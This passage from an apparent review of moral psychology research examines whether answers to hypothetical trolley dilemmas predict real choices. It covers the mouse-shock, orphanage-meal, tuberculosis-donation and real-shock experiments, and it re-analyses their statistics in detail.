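*Do as I say, don't do as I do* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2015) used the same orphanage task and added a version of the footbridge case. Some participants could again save the five meals by clicking a switch. Others could save them only by dragging the photograph of the single child into the path of the ball, using one child to stop the harm to the rest.

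Significantly more people called it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photograph, as is usual with written trolley problems. Based on those judgments, one would expect fewer people to drag than to click, but the shares who acted were similar and did not differ significantly.

Colman, Gold and Pulford's *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* warns that a nonsignificant difference doesn't prove there is none. Losing a meal is also a much milder harm than death, and moving a picture with a mouse is not much like pushing a man. A real footbridge might well put people off more than a switch does. Even so, participants judged the two methods differently, but the difference between the methods had no clear effect on what they did.

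The study also found, using a statistical model, that participants' ratings of how right it was to act were related to what they did. Colman and colleagues conclude that hypothetical moral judgments probably have some predictive power, but this evidence is indirect because the ratings concerned a decision with real consequences. Participants also gave their ratings just after acting or refusing to act, so they had a reason to defend their choice. This could produce an association even if their earlier opinions had no influence.

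Another result may help explain the gap. Observers judged acting to be more right than did the people who had to make the decision. Gold and colleagues suggest that participants see acting as right but still feel that it involves doing something morally discreditable, and that people also act for reasons other than moral rightness. Sie interprets Batson's coin experiments similarly, holding that a person can agree that a choice is the moral one without feeling bound to make it.

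### Virtual reality

Researchers could also simulate the trolley dilemma in virtual reality, where participants see the trolley coming and have to act in the simulation to stop it, instead of reading a paragraph and ticking a box. Navarrete and colleagues, an American team, published one such study in 2012. Gold and colleagues found that British participants in the orphanage task behaved much as the Americans had in the simulation.

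Patil and colleagues (2014) and Francis and colleagues (2016) compared simulated dilemmas with written ones, and both found that people made the consequentialist choice more often in the simulation. With the orphanage meals, by contrast, fewer people acted than said they would. The simulation results are also a little surprising under Greene's theory. If an emotional reaction against harming someone leads people to refuse, we might expect a more vivid scene to make more of them refuse.

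Nobody is harmed in either version, however, and the participants know that the people on the tracks don't exist. These studies therefore show the effect of presenting a hypothetical dilemma with moving images, time pressure and an action to perform instead of a written answer, not the effect of real consequences. FeldmanHall and colleagues' computer tasks also changed people's choices without real stakes, so we should expect a simulation to do the same. Some participants may push more readily because a simulation feels like a game, in which killing a character doesn't matter.

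Choices made in virtual reality are therefore a poor test of whether written dilemmas predict real behavior. The two may agree because people were only pretending both times, and when they disagree, we can't tell which is closer to what the person would do on a real footbridge.

### What was still untested in 2017

By the end of 2017, experiments had shown that the share of people who choose a given act can change considerably between a description and a more realistic version, in a direction that depends on the task. People acted more selfishly with shocks and money than a short description suggested. Compared with answers to descriptions, fewer people harmed one to spare five when the task involved orphanage meals, and more did so in simulations. Colman and colleagues suggest caution in comparing such results, partly because people's preferences about distributing pain differ from those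 about distributing money. Because the direction of the change varied, no single correction would turn hypothetical answers into accurate forecasts.

Very few of the studies had tested whether a person's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict what that same person does. FeldmanHall and colleagues compared different groups, as did Gold and colleagues in comparing the described orphanage task with the real one. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal had given the same people both the hypothetical and the real choice in 2004, but that choice was about contributing to a scholarship fund.

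Testing whether people's answers to a sacrificial dilemma predict their own behavior is harder than comparing groups. Participants who have just said what they would do may act accordingly to look consistent, so researchers need to separate the two parts of the study or disguise the connection. They also need a dilemma on which people disagree, because they can't rank participants who nearly all give the same answer, and enough participants to detect a correlation that is probably no larger than .2. In 2018 Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets published an experiment in which the same people answered trolley problems and then decided whether to divert an electric shock from five mice to one.

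## The 2018 mouse experiment and the replies to it

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) wanted the sacrificial dilemma in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* to have innocent victims who really seemed about to suffer serious harm. They used mice because human victims would have had to consent to being shocked, and the trolley problem requires unwilling victims.

### Five mice, one mouse and a button

The participants were students at Ghent University in Belgium, who received course credit. Of these, 208 first filled in an online questionnaire with ten hypothetical dilemmas of the trolley kind. In most of the dilemmas, saving a group meant harming somebody directly rather than diverting a threat. For each dilemma, students separately rated how appropriate the consequentialist and deontological choices were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each student's average rating of the consequentialist choices measured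 how much they favored them, with an internal consistency of .86.

The questionnaire also measured traits that earlier studies had linked to answers on such dilemmas. People who enjoy hard thinking (need for cognition) or score high on primary psychopathy, a measure of antisocial tendencies, tend to favor the consequentialist choice. People with more empathic concern, a stronger moral identity or more inclination to take other people's perspective tend to reject it. The students also answered questions about their empathy for animals, including three about mice.

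One or two weeks later, the students came to the laboratory one at a time. Fifteen didn't come and one withdrew after learning what the experiment involved, which left 192. Each saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button that sent it to the single mouse. Many students would have heard of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, so the researchers had told them beforehand that this study wasn't about obedience and that they should do whatever they thought best. The machine didn't actually shock any of the mice.

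The remaining 83 students answered the ten dilemmas and then, in the same sitting, read a description of the mouse experiment that ended by asking whether they would press the button. They didn't fill in the trait scales.

### What the researchers found

Of the students who faced the mice, 16% let the shock go to the five, while 34% of those who read the description said they would. From these rates alone, the gap of 18 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 29 points. More students therefore acted than the hypothetical answers suggested, whereas in the orphanage experiment fewer people acted than said they would. The researchers filled the real-choice group first and gave the description to the remaining students, which is weaker than assigning people at random. But the two groups had almost the same average score on the ten dilemmas (2.99 and 2.97), so they probably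 didn't differ much in outlook.

This result, like the virtual-reality results, fits poorly with Greene's theory that emotion drives deontological choices, because real mice should arouse more emotion than described ones. Bostyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that people misjudge what they would do because they have no experience of such situations, or that they use hypothetical answers to show off their principles.

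Responses to the ten dilemmas predicted the described choice. With each additional point on the five-point scale, the odds that a student said they would press the button rose by a factor of 2.14 (p = .030). For the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant (p = .406). None of the trait scales predicted the real choice either.

Students' dilemma scores did predict how they felt about the decision. For each additional point on the dilemmas, students rated their doubt 0.60 points lower and their discomfort 0.70 points lower, both on seven-point scales. Among students who pressed the button, those who scored a point higher pressed about 1.4 seconds sooner. The published test statistics imply correlations of about .23 for doubt, .32 for discomfort and .19 for speed.

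Feelings may have been easier to predict than choices because the choice was so one-sided. Suppose that students vary in their willingness to press the button, and that 84% are willing enough to press it. Recording only whether they pressed discards the differences among those 84%. If scores on the ten dilemmas correlated at .32 with willingness, they would correlate at only about .21 with a yes-or-no choice that splits 84 to 16. This can't be the whole explanation, because doubt and discomfort were also self-reports, and some people may describe themselves as untroubled whatever the question. Empathy for animals likewise correlated with discomfort (.28) but was unrelated to the choice.

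Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior". The claim also appeared in stronger forms. Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant (2018) presented a conference poster that May with "Does Not Predict Real-Life Behavior" in its title, and the British Psychological Society ran an article headlined *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*.

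### Does a significant result in one group and not the other show a difference?

The claim that the dilemmas predict described choices but not real ones rests on comparing two odds ratios, 2.14 for the described choice and 1.35 for the real one. The published figures are enough to check it. The regression estimates the logarithm of the odds ratio, and z is that estimate divided by its standard error. For the real choice, the logarithm of 1.35 is 0.30 and z was 0.83, so the standard error is about 0.36. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.30, from -0.41 to 1.01, which corresponds to an odds ratio between 0.66 and 2.7.

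| | Real choice | Described choice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 192 | 83 |
| Pressed the button, or said they would | 84% | 66% |
| Odds ratio per point on the dilemma scale | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| z | 0.83 | 2.17 |
| Logarithm of the odds ratio | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Standard error | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 95% interval for the odds ratio | 0.66 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |

The interval for the real choice includes both 1, which would mean no association, and 2.14, the estimate for the described choice. The best estimate is that 81% of students who scored one standard deviation below the average would press, compared with 87% of those who scored one standard deviation above it. These figures would be 87% and 80% at the lower end of the interval, and 72% and 91% at the upper end. So the experiment is compatible with dilemma answers having a slightly negative association with the real choice, and also with their predicting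 conduct better than most moral questionnaires do.

To test whether the two associations differ, we subtract one logarithm from the other and divide by the standard error of the difference, which is the square root of 0.36² + 0.35²:

z = (0.76 − 0.30) / 0.50 ≈ 0.9

If the dilemmas predicted both choices equally well, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time.

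A result can be significant in one group and not in another even when the effects are nearly the same. Suppose the log odds ratio is 0.70 in one group and 0.65 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.35. The z values are 2.0 and 1.86, so only the first is significant at the usual 5% level.

Two psychologists, Evans and Brandt, made this objection in one of four commentaries that the journal published in 2019. They tested the difference between the two associations on the raw data and found that it wasn't significant. They also calculated a Bayes factor of 3.47 in favor of no difference, which means the data were 3.47 times as probable if the associations were the same as if they differed.

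Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted that the original paper hadn't tested the difference. But they warned against concluding that the dilemmas predict both choices equally well, because the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. As an analogy, they described a drug company whose large trial of a new cancer drug finds no effect. If the company added a few patients who had received radiotherapy, which works, the combined data would show an overall benefit, and the sample might be too small to show a difference between the two treatments.

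Combining the two groups of students does give that kind of result. Weighted by their precision, the two odds ratios average about 1.7 per point (p ≈ .03), which can't show that the dilemmas predict real choices. But the analogy depends on the large trial being informative. In the table above, the standard error for the 192 students who faced the real choice is no smaller than the one for the other 83. Most of the larger group did the same thing, so each person provided less information, and their scores on the dilemmas also varied a little less. Bostyn and colleagues had stressed that the test on the real choice had more power than the test on the described one, but judging by the standard errors, the two had about the same power.

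Bostyn and Roets also replied with a Bayes factor of their own, 5.11 for a difference in the direction they expected, and concluded that such a difference was about 1.5 times as credible as no difference. That comparison doesn't seem valid. The 5.11 is roughly the probability that the difference is positive (84%) divided by the probability that it is negative (16%), so it doesn't compare a positive difference with no difference. Evans and Brandt's 3.47 compares no difference with differences of any size in either direction. When the two hypotheses are compared directly, no difference is about twice as well supported as a positive one, though that result depends heavily on which differences one considers plausible in advance.

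### How much evidence there is for no association

The same dependence affects the original paper's main evidence that the dilemmas have no bearing on the real choice, a Bayes factor of 5.61. This means the data were 5.61 times as probable if there was no association as if there was one. To calculate how probable the data are if there is an association, researchers must first choose a prior, a distribution of the association sizes they consider plausible before seeing the data.

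The prior for the logarithm of the odds ratio was a bell-like curve with heavy tails, centered on zero. It put half its weight on odds ratios above 6.8 or below 0.15 per point, and associations that strong would be very surprising in this field. When the alternative to no association is mostly a very strong one, a modest estimate such as 1.35 counts in favor of no association. With a prior that puts most of its weight on odds ratios between 0.4 and 2.7 per point, the published estimate gives a Bayes factor of only about 1.4, which is almost no evidence either way. The researchers examined other priors in their supplementary material, but the 5.61 in the paper itself comes from the wide one.

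Bostyn and Roets had a second argument that the missing association was really missing, based on statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. They reported that the real-choice part had 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.74 and 97% power to detect one of 2.14, the value for the described choice. A standard approximation reproduces both figures exactly:

power = the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 − ln(odds ratio) × √(n × p × (1 − p))

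Here n is 192 and p, the share who pressed, is .84. This version of the formula uses an odds ratio per standard deviation of the predictor, but the 2.14 in the original paper appears to be per point on the five-point scale. If it were per standard deviation, the standard error for the real choice would be about 0.20 instead of 0.36. The standard deviation among these students was 0.70 points, so an odds ratio of 2.14 per point is about 1.70 per standard deviation.

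For an odds ratio of 1.70, the formula gives 77% power. That is still too high, since the published standard error is larger than the formula assumes, probably because the analysis also included age, gender and the ratings of the deontological choices. With the published standard error, the power is about 56%. So if the dilemmas had predicted the real choice as well as they predicted the described one, the experiment would have failed to detect the relationship nearly half the time. Reaching 80% power would have required an odds ratio of about 2.75 per point.

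The results for the trait scales are even weaker evidence. Students' scores on the dilemmas correlated at .23 with need for cognition, .24 with primary psychopathy and -.14 with empathic concern. If the dilemmas correlated at .21 with the real choice, the figure Bostyn and Roets give for the described one, and psychopathy affected the choice only through whatever the dilemmas measure, we would expect psychopathy to correlate with the choice at .24 × .21, or .05. A study of 192 people would detect that about one time in ten. The other 83 students weren't given the trait scales, so we also don't know whether the scales would have predicted the described choice any better.

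Earlier research had suggested that people who endorse sacrificing one for many may simply care less about harming the one. Bostyn and colleagues found no significant correlation between psychopathy and the real choice, and argued that students who pressed did so out of "a genuine concern for the greater good". That may well be true of most of them, since four in five students pressed and that many people don't usually share an antisocial motive. But the lack of a significant correlation adds little evidence for it.

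### Two ratings or one

Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, questioned how the researchers had scored the dilemmas. (Greene is the Joshua Greene of the brain-imaging study.) In nearly all such research, people judge only the proposed act, such as pushing the man, weighing it against leaving him alone. In the mouse study, students rated the two options separately. The two ratings were almost independent (r = -.12), so a student could call both options appropriate. We therefore can't tell from either rating alone which option the student would pick.

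Plunkett and Greene therefore subtracted the rating of the deontological choice from that of the consequentialist one and used the difference to predict who pressed the button. The odds ratio was 1.56 and the p value was .077, or .038 in a one-sided test for the expected direction. Their Bayes factor was 0.95, so the data favored neither hypothesis. Part of the drop from 5.61 comes from how they rescaled the scores, which in effect narrows the prior, but they were right that this analysis doesn't support the claim of no association.

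In their reply, Bostyn and Roets object that a difference score loses information, because students who rate both options high and students who rate both low all score about zero. Using it also assumes that the two ratings matter equally, and the score can't explain more of the variation than the original analysis, which already included both ratings. Bostyn and Roets caution against reading much into marginal results, particularly since the deontological ratings didn't predict the described choice.

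The difference between the two ratings does contain less information than the ratings themselves. But the question was how people choose between two options, and the difference is a sensible way to measure that with one number. Neither side preregistered its analysis, so neither p value deserves much trust. Both analyses use the same 192 students and find a weak association in the expected direction.

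### How real the choice was

Colman, Gold and Pulford, who had run the experiments with orphanage meals, also wrote a commentary. They pointed out that the mouse experiment wasn't the first trolley problem with real consequences, and that their own had found a level difference in the opposite direction. Bostyn and Roets apologized for not citing them but argued that the experiments differ in important ways. The meals wouldn't have existed without the experiment, so the children gained no matter what the participants did, and the losses happened weeks later on another continent. The students in Ghent had living animals in front of them and believed, or were meant to believe, that they were about to cause pain.

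It is unclear how many students believed the shock was real. Because Milgram's study is so famous, Colman and colleagues asked whether the participants or the experimenters had been deceived. After the experiment, students rated how sure they had been that no shock would come, from 0% (certain it would) to 100% (certain it wouldn't). The average was 55.1%. Only 12 were completely certain that no shock would come, and only four of those said they had felt no discomfort. The average discomfort was 5.34 out of 7. Students gave these ratings during the debriefing, where they also learned that the shocks were fake, so hindsight may have led them to overstate their earlier suspicion.

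Leaving out the most skeptical students didn't change the results. Still, the typical student seems to have thought the shock was possible rather than certain. That uncertainty doesn't alter the comparison between five mice and one, but it makes pressing the button less unpleasant and may have helped raise the share who pressed.

Bostyn and Roets answer that the deception itself can't have caused the students' doubt, because the students would have been just as skeptical when the 20-second timer started if the mice were really going to be shocked. That is right about a single experiment, but Colman and colleagues were also worried about what happens when students hear that psychologists lie to them. Bostyn and Roets concede that this may harm later studies.

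Colman and colleagues also pointed out that the ten dilemmas asked whether an act was appropriate, while the laboratory session recorded what students did. Bostyn and Roets didn't answer this directly. Nobody asked the students whether pressing the button was right. If a student rejected sacrifices in the questionnaire and then pressed the button, we can't tell whether they judged the mouse case differently or acted against their own judgment, and only the latter would be a judgment-action gap.

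The choice of animals is a more obvious limitation. Bostyn and colleagues cite research suggesting that people treat animals much as they treat human out-groups, and report that students' empathy for animals didn't change any of the main results. This reduces the concern, but the harm was also much milder than in the ten dilemmas, in which people die. The compatibility principle implies that ratings of how appropriate it is to kill a person shouldn't predict very well whether someone will redirect a shock between cages. The researchers reply that the same mismatch applied to the hypothetical mouse choice, which the dilemmas did predict. The mismatch therefore can't explain why the dilemmas would predict the hypothetical choice better than the real one, if they do, but it could easily weaken both associations.

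The timing could also produce a difference between the groups. The 83 students answered the ten dilemmas and the described mouse question in one sitting, on paper or screen, so a passing mood or a wish to seem consistent could make their answers more alike. The other 192 faced the mice a week or two after the dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people's answers to the same sacrificial dilemma shift noticeably over about a week. Isolating the effect of real consequences would have required the same delay in both groups.

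The written description of the mouse choice was the closest hypothetical match to the real one, but the experiment didn't test whether a student's answer to it predicts what that student does, because no student both read the description and faced the mice. Of the students who read the description, 66% said they would press the button, while 84% of those who faced the mice pressed it. The answers might still have predicted who was more likely to press, if the 16% who refused came mostly from those who would have said they'd refuse.

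### What dilemmas are for

In the remaining commentary, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang didn't dispute the findings but doubted that predicting conduct is the right test of dilemmas. Hardly anyone will ever have to decide whom a trolley kills, but everyone judges people who make comparable decisions, such as health economists who put a price on human lives. Dilemmas can show what people think the moral rules are and how they judge someone who breaks them, whether or not they would follow the rules themselves.

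Bostyn and Roets largely agree with Białek and colleagues, but think trolley-like choices are more common, because every white lie does a small wrong for the sake of a greater good. If so, hypothetical dilemmas are less likely to predict what people do, since telling a white lie resembles pushing a stranger off a bridge even less than shocking a mouse does.

Plunkett and Greene go further and call it a misunderstanding to expect dilemmas to forecast what individuals do. They are interested in the contrast between cases. Most people approve of diverting the trolley with a switch and disapprove of pushing a man in front of it, although the same number of people die either way. The contrast is puzzling because the same person makes both judgments, and Plunkett and Greene attribute it to an emotional reaction to the push. They compare dilemmas to the flashing checkerboards that vision scientists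 use to provoke a strong response. In their view, complaining that dilemmas don't predict behavior is like complaining that a visual illusion doesn't measure how good your eyesight is. The dilemmas would still show the contrast if everyone gave identical answers, yes to the switch and no to the push.

A dilemma that everyone answers the same way can't rank people, though it can still be excellent for studying how minds work. But many researchers have used the dilemmas to tell people apart. The published evidence for Greene's theory includes correlations between dilemma answers and psychopathy or need for cognition, as Bostyn and Roets point out in the case of need for cognition. Plunkett and Greene also cite groups such as psychopaths and patients with certain brain injuries, who have moral problems in real life and give more consequentialist answers to footbridge-type cases. This is a kind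 of prediction about differences between people, but it concerns extreme groups and gives little evidence about whether the dilemmas can rank ordinary students.

Bostyn and Roets reply that their experiment did study processes within people, as Greene's own research does. They argue that comparing a described dilemma with a real one, like comparing the switch case with the footbridge case, shows what changes when one feature of the situation changes. They also see no reason to choose between the two uses. Conway and Kahane take up a related dispute in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. Conway argues that dilemmas can't show whether ordinary people are utilitarians or deontologists but can help researchers study the processes behind their judgments. Kahane responds that the moral dilemmas we care about go far beyond trolley problems.

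If we accept Plunkett and Greene's defense, the dilemmas remain useful as experimental tools, but we have to give up much of the claim that a person's score on them describes that person's moral character. Anyone who gives people ten trolley problems and reports that one participant is "a consequentialist" is relying on that claim, and needs evidence about what people with such scores do to support it.

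### Later work on the same question

In their reply to Plunkett and Greene, Bostyn and Roets called for preregistered replications with more statistical power. Bostyn, Dierckx and colleagues published a replication of the mouse experiment in 2025. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) writes that attempts to study sacrificial dilemmas with mice have "yielded mixed results". By then, a different team led by Bostyn had run experiments with people instead of mice as the potential victims. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that in those experiments, which had 794 participants and real shocks, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did.

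## Larger experiments with real consequences, 2024 to 2026

In 2018, Bostyn et al. concluded from an experiment with 192 students and a fake shock to mice that hypothetical dilemmas don't predict real behavior. Three larger studies have since revised that conclusion. Answers to hypothetical trolley problems do help predict what people choose when a similar dilemma has real consequences. But people's decisions in trolley problems, real or imagined, barely predict how they behave in other moral situations, including some that philosophers would put in the same category.

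### A trolley problem with tuberculosis patients

In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) put human lives at stake without deceiving anyone. They worked with Operation ASHA, a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. A donation of €380 pays for the treatment of five patients, one of whom would, on average, otherwise die. Nobody knows which patient that is, so the donation saves a "statistical" life.

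Participants learned that the researchers had set aside €380 to treat five patients in one Indian state. They could leave the money there and save one life, or redirect it to another state, where the researchers would triple it and treat 15 patients, saving three lives but letting the one in the first state die. On the screen, a skull moved along a track toward three figures, and pulling a slider sent it toward a single figure instead. Some participants knew that the choice was hypothetical, while the others knew that each decision had a 10% chance of taking effect. The researchers carried out 23 decisions, which paid for the treatment of 265 patients.

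The sample was 593 people, mostly students, who completed two online sessions a week apart. As planned in advance, the analysis excluded the fastest participants and those who would rather give €2 to a stranger than €15 to children with cancer, which left 548.

Making the lives real made almost no difference to people's choices. When the lives were imaginary, 21% made the deontological choice of leaving the donation where it was, compared with 24% when they were real. In the ordinary story about a train, 26% and 25% of the same two groups refused to divert it. If the groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for the effect of real lives runs from about 4 percentage points fewer refusals to 10 points more. That rules out a gap close to the 18 points in the mouse experiment, which was also in the opposite direction. It doesn't quite rule out a gap as large as the one Gold and colleagues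 found among British participants with the orphanage meals.

A 10% chance of consequences can be enough to change what people choose. Bénabou and colleagues tested this with a different choice about the same donation, in which people could take money for themselves or have a patient's life saved, and a similar chance that the choice would take effect changed behavior drastically. This suggests that level differences are a bigger problem when an honest answer would reveal that the person wants the money. In the tuberculosis dilemma, participants had nothing to gain either way, so they had less reason to flatter themselves.

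More importantly, individuals' choices about the tuberculosis patients correlated at .50 with their answers to the train story a week earlier or later. That correlation and the overall rates imply that about 57% of those who refused to divert the train also refused to redirect the donation, against about 10% of everyone else. The correlation is far stronger than anything in the mouse experiment, and not so far below the average of .66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found when people judged the same dilemma twice.

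The .50 needs two qualifications. It pools people whose tuberculosis choice was real with people whose choice was imaginary, although Bénabou and colleagues report that their results don't change when they use only one of the groups. The skull on its track also looks a lot like a trolley problem, so participants who remembered their earlier answer may have repeated it to be consistent.

Some readers will also doubt that redirecting a donation is the same as killing somebody with a train. Bénabou and colleagues describe the dilemma as identical to the classical one, but acknowledge that the person in the first state is, more precisely, not saved. Still, the high correlation suggests that many participants treated the two cases alike.

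### Five other games

If people refuse to sacrifice one person for three because they generally respect moral rules, they should also refuse to lie, bribe or break rules for a good cause. Bénabou and colleagues tested this by having the same participants play five more games. Four of the games added conditions to a choice between €15 for a children's cancer charity and €2 for another participant. Without those conditions, 93% picked the charity.

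| Game | What the consequentialist choice required | Share who refused | r with refusing in the tuberculosis dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Telling another participant a lie that costs them €2, to trigger the €15 donation | 39% | .16 |
| Bribe | Paying €2 to another participant, who will then trigger a €20 donation instead of €15 | 20% | .05 |
| Statement | Declaring support for the destruction of the environment, anonymously, to trigger the donation | 44% | .06 |
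| Group donation | Giving €2 to someone, instead of making a symbolic choice for a donation that others have already destroyed | 32% | .05 |
| Traffic lights | Walking a stick figure through red lights that nobody enforces, to lose less of one's own money | 37% | .03 |

Only the correlation with lying is statistically significant. About 54% of those who refused to redirect the tuberculosis donation also refused to lie, compared with about 35% of the others. The connection makes some sense, since both decisions involve wronging one person to help several. The 95% intervals for the remaining correlations reach up to about .14, so any links there are at most weak.

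The participants also played six games in which they traded off their own money against other people's. In one, the dictator game, they divided €20 between themselves and a charity. Trolley choices did not predict behavior in these games either, with correlations between -.05 and .05. People who refused the sacrifice gave the charity €6.50 on average, and people who accepted it gave 13 cents more. Bénabou and colleagues contrast this result with earlier research in which observers rated people who make deontological choices as more moral and trustworthy.

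None of the other ends-against-means games did better than the trolley. The 15 correlations between pairs of the six choices average .04, and the highest is .19, between refusing to bribe and refusing to make the statement. People were about as inconsistent as they would be if they made each choice independently. In that case, the chance of never choosing deontologically would be the product of the six shares who accepted, .80 × .78 × .68 × .63 × .61 × .56, or 9%. The other rows are calculated the same way, and the observed shares, which the paper gives only roughly, are very close to the calculated ones.

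| Deontological choices out of six | Observed | Expected if the choices were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 10% | 9% |
| One | about 27% | 28% |
| Two or three | about 50% | 55% |
| Four or more | about 10% | 9% |

Averaging over many acts supported treating honesty as a trait, but it doesn't help much here. If single choices correlate at .04, the average of six has a reliability of about .2. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching .7 would take more than 50 different games, compared with about ten of the honesty tests, so any underlying tendency isn't of much use for prediction.

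Confusion probably doesn't explain the low correlations, although the rules of these games are fairly intricate. Bénabou and colleagues gave 122 other people versions with the payoffs reversed, so that telling the truth or praising the environment triggered the donation. Between 88% and 96% chose the option that both moral principles recommend, which shows that most people understood the games. The correlations also stayed near zero after the researchers excluded participants who had failed comprehension or memory checks.

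Yes-or-no choices also limit how high a correlation can be, particularly when one option is much more popular in one game than in another. Because 22% refused in the trolley game and 44% in the statement game, the correlation between the two games could not have exceeded .60, which is still far above the observed .06. The six money games remained consistent with one another even when the researchers reduced them to yes or no.

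The researchers found consistency in the money games. How much people gave in the dictator game correlated at .20 to .40 with how much they trusted a stranger with money, returned money to someone who had trusted them, paid into a shared fund or rewarded another player. The correlation was .65 with a version of the game in which they took money from the charity instead of giving it. The average correlation between pairs of the nine measures taken from these games was about .33.

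Bénabou and colleagues conclude that their sample contains no consistently deontological people and few consistently consequentialist ones, and that which principle people follow depends on context. Their data do show that the participants can't be sorted into two types, but the participants may still have had stable principles. Somebody who thinks lying is always wrong but sees nothing wrong with a €2 payment to a stranger would look inconsistent in this analysis, even if they gave the same answers every time. The researchers call any choice that passes up the better outcome "deontological", whether it reflects honesty, disgust, obedience or a taste for symbolic gestures. Only repeating each game would distinguish such narrow principles from whim. The closest thing to a repeat was the pair of trolley problems, where answers correlated at .50.

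### What the questionnaires predicted

The same participants filled in the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so the study is also one of the few to compare both with a range of choices involving real money. The table shows correlations with four of the choices. The first three are scored as refusals, so a negative correlation means people with higher scores were more willing to lie, endorse the statement or sacrifice the one.

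| Score | Refused the tuberculosis sacrifice | Refused to lie | Refused the statement | Amount given to charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford scale: instrumental harm | -.29 | -.11 | -.07 | .00 |
| Oxford scale: impartial beneficence | -.12 | -.15 | .03 | .22 |
| Care | -.06 | -.03 | .03 | .19 |
| Fairness | .00 | -.02 | -.03 | .17 |
| Loyalty | -.06 | -.08 | .15 | .01 |
| Authority | .00 | -.04 | .13 | -.02 |
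| Purity | .05 | -.10 | .17 | .00 |

(In their text, Bénabou and colleagues give the two Oxford correlations with the tuberculosis dilemma as -.43 and -.21. Their full table of correlations has those numbers against the train story, and the lower ones shown here against the tuberculosis dilemma.)

The two halves of the Oxford scale predicted different behavior, as their content would suggest. Instrumental harm, acceptance of hurting some people for the greater good, was most strongly linked to the dilemma about sacrificing one for three and had no link to generosity. Impartial beneficence, equal concern for everyone's good, was related to donating and only weakly to the sacrifice. This is some of the best evidence that the scale measures two separate things, because it comes from behavior rather than another questionnaire.

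The moral foundations did worse. Care and fairness correlated with giving to charity at just under .2, about what one would expect from research on general values. None of the five foundations was related to the tuberculosis choice. Bénabou and colleagues write that the questionnaire was unrelated to behavior in any of the ends-against-means games, which is a little too strong. With 548 people, a correlation of about .08 is statistically significant, and 7 of the 30 correlations between foundations and games are larger than that, when chance alone would produce one or two. People who cared more about purity were somewhat less willing to declare support for destroying the environment (.17), pay the bribe (.14) or abandon a lost donation (.12), though slightly more willing to lie. Even the strongest of these correlations explains only about 3% of the variance.

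The order of the tasks could have affected the right-hand column. Participants filled in the questionnaires after the money games, in the same session, so anyone who had just kept €20 from a charity might have toned down their answers about how much suffering matters. The tuberculosis choice took place a week apart from the questionnaires, so the -.29 for instrumental harm is the cleaner of the two results.

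### Electric shocks for people

A team led by Dries Bostyn went back to electric shocks, this time with human volunteers who really received them. The volunteers worked with the researchers and had agreed to painful but harmless shocks. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024) described a first experiment with 438 participants, and *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* added a second, bringing the total to 794.

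Participants first answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas, including a trolley problem and one about a general who must decide whether to bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later they came to the laboratory and met three people with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three were about to receive a shock. The participant could let this happen or have the third person shocked instead. In one version, participants had to walk up to that person, look at them and press a button on their shoulder.

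The hypothetical answers predicted what people did, but descriptions of how well they did so differ. According to the abstract of the published paper, they "moderately predict" the real choice. Writing for a general audience in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Neither description includes a number. Psychologists usually call a correlation of .1 small and one of .3 moderate, so a value between the two would be compatible with both descriptions. With the 438 people in the first experiment, a correlation below about .09 would not have been significant. In the binomial display, correlations of .1 and .3 correspond to splits of 55 against 45 and 65 against 35. Even a correlation of .3 would be a poor basis for predicting one person's choice. Still, a correlation of .1 would be evidence against the 2018 claim that dilemmas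 have no predictive value, and the new result comes from a much larger sample and a dilemma that nobody had reason to think was fake.

Physical closeness made no significant difference. People were about as likely to have the third person shocked when they had to press the button on that person's shoulder as when they could do it from a distance. In written dilemmas, people are less willing to harm someone through personal contact, as in the footbridge case, than from a distance, as in the switch case. That pattern did not appear in people's conduct here or in the orphanage experiment, where participants dragged a child's photograph, though the harm was mild both times.

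Every participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third reversed their decision, mostly in order to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that the first decision "told us nothing" about the second. Whether a switching rate of one third supports that depends on how many people chose each option. If a share p picks the more popular option in each round, and the two choices are unrelated, the proportion who switch should be

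2 × p × (1 − p)

| Share choosing the more popular option in each round | Switchers expected if the choices are unrelated | Correlation between rounds if a third switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | .33 |
| 60% | 48% | .31 |
| 70% | 42% | .21 |
| 79% | 33% | 0 |

The statement is exactly right if about 79% of people made the same choice in each round, a share not far from the 84% who pressed the button for the mice. If opinion was more evenly divided, a third switching would mean that the first decision did carry some information about the second. (The calculation assumes that the shares stayed the same, and they may not have, since people who wanted to even things out would have moved from the popular option to the other one.)

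The near-zero correlation between the two rounds does not mean the choices were noise, though psychologists would usually read it that way. Some participants repeated their choice because they had a view about harming one to spare two. Others reversed it because they had a view about fairness, and one explained having "consciously decided to do the opposite" of the first choice. These two patterns cancel out in the correlation. Averaging the two rounds would add another error, because it would score a person who cares about sharing the burden as halfway between consequentialist and deontological.

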